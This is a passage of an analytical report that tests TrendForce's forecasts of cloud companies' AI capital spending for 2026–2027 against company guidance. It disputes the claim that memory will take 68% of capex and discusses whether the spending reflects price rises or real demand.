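| Alphabet | 132.0 | 51.4 | 195–205 | 63–73 |
| Meta | 85.8 | 34.9 | 135–145 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 118.1 | 45.2 | 170 | 52 |
| Total | over 515 | over 210 | 720–740 | 205–225 |

The Microsoft row is the sum of the three quarterly figures the company reported, and Amazon's nine-month figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

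The total looks easy to reach only because of Amazon. Alphabet would have to spend at least 23% more than in the third quarter, and Meta at least 41% more. Microsoft expects to spend over $50 billion, which matches the table. But Amazon could cut its spending almost in half and still reach $220 billion.

This is partly a measurement problem, because Fitzgerald's figures for Amazon include finance leases and Amazon's guidance doesn't. He says AWS's $51.1 billion was over 73% of Amazon's capex in the third quarter, which implies a total of about $70 billion. If that total excludes finance leases, the leases came to almost $9 billion that quarter, compared with $2.9 billion in all of 2025. Even if leases were that large in each of the first three quarters, Amazon would need to spend only about $67 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its guidance, slightly less than in the third. Chittum (2026),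 in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, confirms that Amazon kept its forecast at about $220 billion on 29 October, so either it expects spending to level off or the forecast is cautious.

If Amazon instead matches its third-quarter spending, including leases, and the other three companies meet their guidance, the four will spend $243–263 billion in the fourth quarter and about $760–780 billion over the year.

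TrendForce's forecast requires slightly more than that. If Oracle and the Chinese companies spend the $154 billion implied in August, the other four would have to spend about $288 billion in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast, 37% more than in the third. Their spending rose 22% between the second and third quarters. On these assumptions, TrendForce's total is $25–45 billion (3–5%) too high, whereas its 2025 forecast was too low by a similar margin. Higher spending by Oracle or ByteDance could easily close the gap.

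### The forecast for 2027

The companies have given almost no guidance for 2027 to compare with TrendForce's forecast of $1.53 trillion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft has forecast capex growth in its financial year to June 2027 but has given no amount.

TrendForce raised its 2027 total by about $200 billion between early August and October. Roughly half of the increase comes from a higher 2026 figure, since 50% growth on $957 billion gives about $1.44 trillion instead of $1.33 trillion. The rest comes from raising the growth rate from 50% to 60%. If TrendForce's 2026 figure is too high, its 2027 figure probably is too.

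In late August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gave a figure close to TrendForce's from the start of that month. The S&P figure may cover fewer companies, since the report's cash flow forecast refers to the six largest. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will probably spend about $1 trillion together. That would be 37% growth on their 2026 guidance, well below the 60% that TrendForce forecasts for its nine companies.

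TrendForce's record of forecasting this far ahead consists of one forecast. In October 2025, it expected the eight companies' capex to grow by 24% in 2026. Its current figures imply that they will spend about 75% more that year than it forecast then.

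## Whether the total measures demand for AI infrastructure

TrendForce expects the nine companies' capex to rise 106% in 2026, but worldwide shipments of AI servers to rise only 32.2%. Higher prices explain part of the gap. The total is therefore a better guide to how much money suppliers will receive than to how much equipment the cloud companies will get.

### Why suppliers watch it

A few companies buy a large share of the world's AI equipment. In the quarter to late October 2026, hyperscalers (a common name for the largest cloud companies) accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These companies publish their spending and guidance, which are among the best clues a maker of memory chips or cooling equipment has to its future orders.

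TrendForce itself uses the total as a measure of demand for AI infrastructure. In August it linked the 90% rise in capex to its higher forecast for growth in AI server shipments, which it raised from 28% to nearly 31%. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) cited capex growth of 79% to support a forecast that sales of NAND flash storage chips would almost quadruple to $270.6 billion. The trade press also uses the total this way. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026) presented the October total as evidence of demand for servers and components.

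Timing complicates this measure because budgets can come before orders, but reported capex comes after them. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) compared TrendForce's forecast with results from Dell, which took $60.9 billion of AI orders in the quarter to July and recorded $16.4 billion of AI server revenue. At that rate, Dell's $95 billion backlog was worth almost six quarters of sales, so those orders will appear very late in the buyers' accounts.

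### Price and quantity

TrendForce's forecast for 2026 capex has changed far more than its forecast for servers.

| Growth expected in 2026 | October 2025 | January–February 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capex | 24% | 61% | about 90% | 106% |
| AI server shipments | over 20% | over 28% | nearly 31% | 32.2% |

The shipment figures are worldwide, and the capex total has included ByteDance since May, but neither fact explains much of the gap. Over the year, TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth by 82 percentage points and its forecast of shipment growth by about 12.

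In October, TrendForce forecast that AI servers would be worth about $479 billion in 2026 and nearly $920 billion in 2027, an increase of 92%, according to 金融界. It expects shipments to grow by nearly 36%, so the average value per server would rise by about 41% (1.92 ÷ 1.36). Based on TrendForce's July estimate of almost 2.8 million AI servers for 2026, the average would rise from roughly $171,000 to $242,000.

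The increase in value per server is smaller in 2026. If TrendForce's old forecast of $298 billion for 2025 was about right, value per server is rising by around 22% this year. In October 2025, TrendForce expected AI server revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026 and shipments by more than 20%, which suggests that revenue per server would rise by only about 8%.

Part of the higher price per server reflects greater computing power rather than inflation. TrendForce expects orders in 2027 to consist mainly of complete racks such as Nvidia's GB300 and VR200 and AMD's Helios. A buyer could pay 41% more per server and still pay less for each calculation, but TrendForce's free releases don't include the data on computing power needed to check this.

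Prices of older or simpler products are a better test of inflation. In April, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200, a GPU already on sale, to rise by up to 20% by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). Stolarski and colleagues at IDC found that servers without any AI accelerator cost 33.5% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, although their specifications may also have improved. By contrast, Dell's AI server revenue doubled mainly because it sold more units, according to EconoTimes.

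TrendForce's reasons for raising its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% all concern price or timing. It expects complete servers to cost more and says shortages are pushing up component quotes. Some component suppliers are also asking for payment in advance to guarantee delivery, which brings spending forward without increasing the amount bought.

TrendForce separates out higher component costs only for Microsoft. In April, Microsoft allowed $25 billion for these costs, or 13% of its budget, but the share could be quite different at companies that locked in prices earlier.

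In August, TrendForce described how the total could rise without an increase in demand. Nvidia and other suppliers can use the high price of memory to justify charging more, and the cloud companies may then have to raise capex just to buy the number of chips they had already planned. They could also cut the memory in each system.

### The claim that memory will take 68% of capex

TrendForce's August estimate that memory takes 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is doubtful, and its estimate of 68% for 2027 is almost certainly wrong.

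TrendForce reported that contract prices for server DRAM, the working memory in a server, rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and expected them to rise about 270% more in 2026. For the solid-state drives that servers use for storage, the figures were 35% and 235%. TrendForce thought the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, could rise by 70–140% in 2027.

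But TrendForce's forecasts imply that spending on processors, buildings, networks and power equipment would fall by about 9% in 2027, a year when it expects AI server shipments to grow by more than a third. If memory takes 47% of capex in 2026, everything else takes 53%. In 2027, everything else would take 32%. TrendForce expected capex to grow by 50% that year, so that share would equal 48% of the 2026 total (0.32 × 1.5). Even with the 60% growth TrendForce forecast in October, non-memory spending would fall by 3%.

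The dollar amounts are hard to believe too. A 68% share of the $1.3 trillion that TrendForce forecast in early August would be $884 billion, and the same share of the roughly $1.38 trillion implied by its late-August growth rates would be $938 billion. Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, forecast total memory sales of $1,075.5 billion worldwide in 2027. Nine companies would be buying 82–87% of that, leaving very little for all the world's phones, PCs, cars and other data centres. TrendForce itself forecast a larger memory market of more than $1.28 trillion, but the nine would still need about 70% of it.

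TrendForce's server forecast creates a similar problem. TrendForce expects AI servers to make up about 81% of the value of all servers in 2027, so the whole market would be worth about $1.14 trillion. The nine companies' memory would then cost around 80% as much as all the servers sold worldwide. The server figure may exclude some memory, for example if a cloud company buys it directly and hands it to the manufacturer. That is unlikely to explain such a high percentage, especially as TrendForce names memory as the main reason server prices are rising.

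Nvidia's accounts also support this. Its gross margin was about 75% in the latest quarter, so all its production costs came to about 25% of its revenue. It expects a margin of 71–72% in the next quarter, which would raise those costs to 28–29% of revenue. On average, memory can't make up a larger share of Nvidia's prices than that. Chips that a cloud company designs for itself carry a smaller markup, so memory could be a larger share of their cost.

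Other estimates are much lower. SemiAnalysis put memory at about 30% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* (2026) gives about 30% of data-centre investment for 2026 and 36% for 2027, but these figures come from SemiAnalysis, so they aren't independent support. SemiAnalysis later became more bullish. Castellano's *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the Winners* (2026) reports that the firm now expects memory to exceed 40% of spending on Nvidia's AI systems in 2027, but that spending excludes buildings and power.

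Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* estimates that memory was 63% of the cost of the parts in AI chips by late 2025. That is close to 68%, but it measures something different, because it is a share of the cost before the chip company adds its margin. If parts are a quarter of the chip's price, memory is only about 16% of that price.

TrendForce did not explain its calculation in the August release. It may have divided the value of all server memory sold worldwide by the capex of the nine companies, even though other companies buy much of that memory. The 2026 figures fit this explanation. TrendForce expected HBM and standard server modules to take 51% of DRAM supply by capacity, which would be worth about $316 billion at average prices. Adding 43% of NAND sales would bring the total to $432 billion, or 47% of the roughly $920 billion of capex. This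 is only a guess, and other methods could give the same number.

TrendForce does not appear to have corrected the claim, and nobody seems to have challenged it publicly. Evertiq repeated it without comment. 龙 (2026), in *AI存储税”！Trendforce称：2027年，存储将占主要云厂资本开支的68%*, wrote on a Chinese financial news site that almost 70 of every 100 yuan of capex would go to memory in 2027. The press account of TrendForce's October forecast mentions memory shortages but not the 68%.

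There is good evidence for the weaker claim that memory is taking a fast-growing share of the budget. Deloitte notes that memory sales have grown mostly because prices have risen, as the quantity shipped has grown little. Cloud companies may therefore increase their capital spending on memory and get hardly any more of it.

### Spending outside the nine companies

TrendForce's October forecast names Tesla and CoreWeave among the companies outside the nine that keep buying AI servers. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer company that mainly rents out AI computing. For 2027, TrendForce also expects purchases by government-backed projects and developers of large language models. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is also outside the nine.

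These buyers are growing faster than the hyperscalers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers, a group it calls "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise", rose 195% from a year earlier to $47.5 billion. Its total data-centre revenue rose 110%, so hyperscale revenue grew about 71% and its share of the total fell from roughly 69% to 56%.

IDC's figures show a similar shift. Manufacturers that sell directly to data-centre owners, mostly hyperscalers, took 53.9% of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 60.6% a year earlier. Neither Nvidia's figures nor IDC's cover exactly the same nine companies as TrendForce's. Nvidia's exclude Google's TPUs, for example, and Nvidia has little data-centre business in China. But a forecaster who looked only at those nine companies would miss much of the growth.

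Spending by the two groups overlaps somewhat, because TrendForce's total can include a server that a neocloud buys if a company like Microsoft rents it under a finance lease.

In June the research firm Dell'Oro raised its forecast for worldwide data-centre capex in 2026 to more than $1 trillion, as IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reported. TrendForce's total for nine companies was then about $830 billion. The ratio of the two figures, 83%, overstates the nine companies' share of data-centre spending, because TrendForce's total also covers things like Amazon's warehouses and Dell'Oro's figure is only a minimum. Deloitte, however, expects hyperscalers alone to spend more than $1 trillion in 2026.

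AI servers make up a smaller share of the nine companies' capex than the headlines suggest. All the AI servers shipped in 2026 will be worth about half of the nine companies' $957 billion capex, and other customers will buy many of them. If the nine buy 56–100% of these servers, AI servers will make up 28–50% of their capex.

Ordinary servers are harder to classify. TrendForce says AI agents need more CPUs to schedule work and prepare data, and that the usual ratio is moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four or fewer. Dell'Oro also sees hyperscalers buying general-purpose equipment for both AI agents and normal cloud growth, so leaving out every ordinary server would understate AI demand.

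### Customers' demand or companies' expectations

Cloud revenue is the best evidence that customers want the computing power. Chittum reported that in the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Executives have an interest in saying this, but buyers report shortages too. SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that it asked every neocloud it knew for a small cluster of AI chips and found that other customers had already taken them all.

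If supply is limiting spending, capex understates demand. SemiAnalysis argues that hyperscalers would spend even more if factories could make enough chips. IDC says power, cooling and the readiness of buildings also limit spending. Microsoft, for example, cut its guidance in October because of late deliveries, not weak demand. In a market like this, capex mostly measures what suppliers can deliver and the price they can charge. It could also keep rising for some time after demand weakened, as suppliers filled the backlog of orders.

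The analyst firm Objective Analysis takes the opposite view. According to Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?*, the firm worries that fear of missing out is driving hyperscalers to add equipment faster than their customers are increasing their spending on AI. It tests this by looking at capex as a share of revenue. TrendForce expected that share to reach 34% for the nine companies in 2026, up from about 22–23% in 2025 if their revenue is growing by 15–20%.

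This test is fairly crude because most of the nine companies earn a lot of money outside AI. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% to 12% between the second and third quarters, which raises Alphabet's ratio even if demand for AI computing stays the same. Meta uses most of its AI computing to improve its own advertising and apps, so it has no cloud revenue to compare with its capex.

Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, went from positive $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. Even a company with strong demand has to build before it can charge customers, so this doesn't prove that demand is weak. But Amazon must draw on its savings or raise money to keep building at this rate, and investors may lose patience even if demand stays strong. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its third-quarter results.

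Cloud revenue isn't quite final demand either, because some of the biggest customers are AI companies that pay for computing partly with investors' money, so their spending also depends on expectations.

There is much stronger evidence that customers are using existing capacity than that they will want everything the companies plan to buy in 2027. Some current orders may also be early purchases. IDC says buyers are securing parts and finished systems further ahead, which it considers "consistent with inventory buildup" before shortages. Dell'Oro likewise thinks companies may have brought some spending forward to avoid price rises later in 2026. If so, part of the growth in TrendForce's 2026 total is spending that would otherwise have happened in later years.
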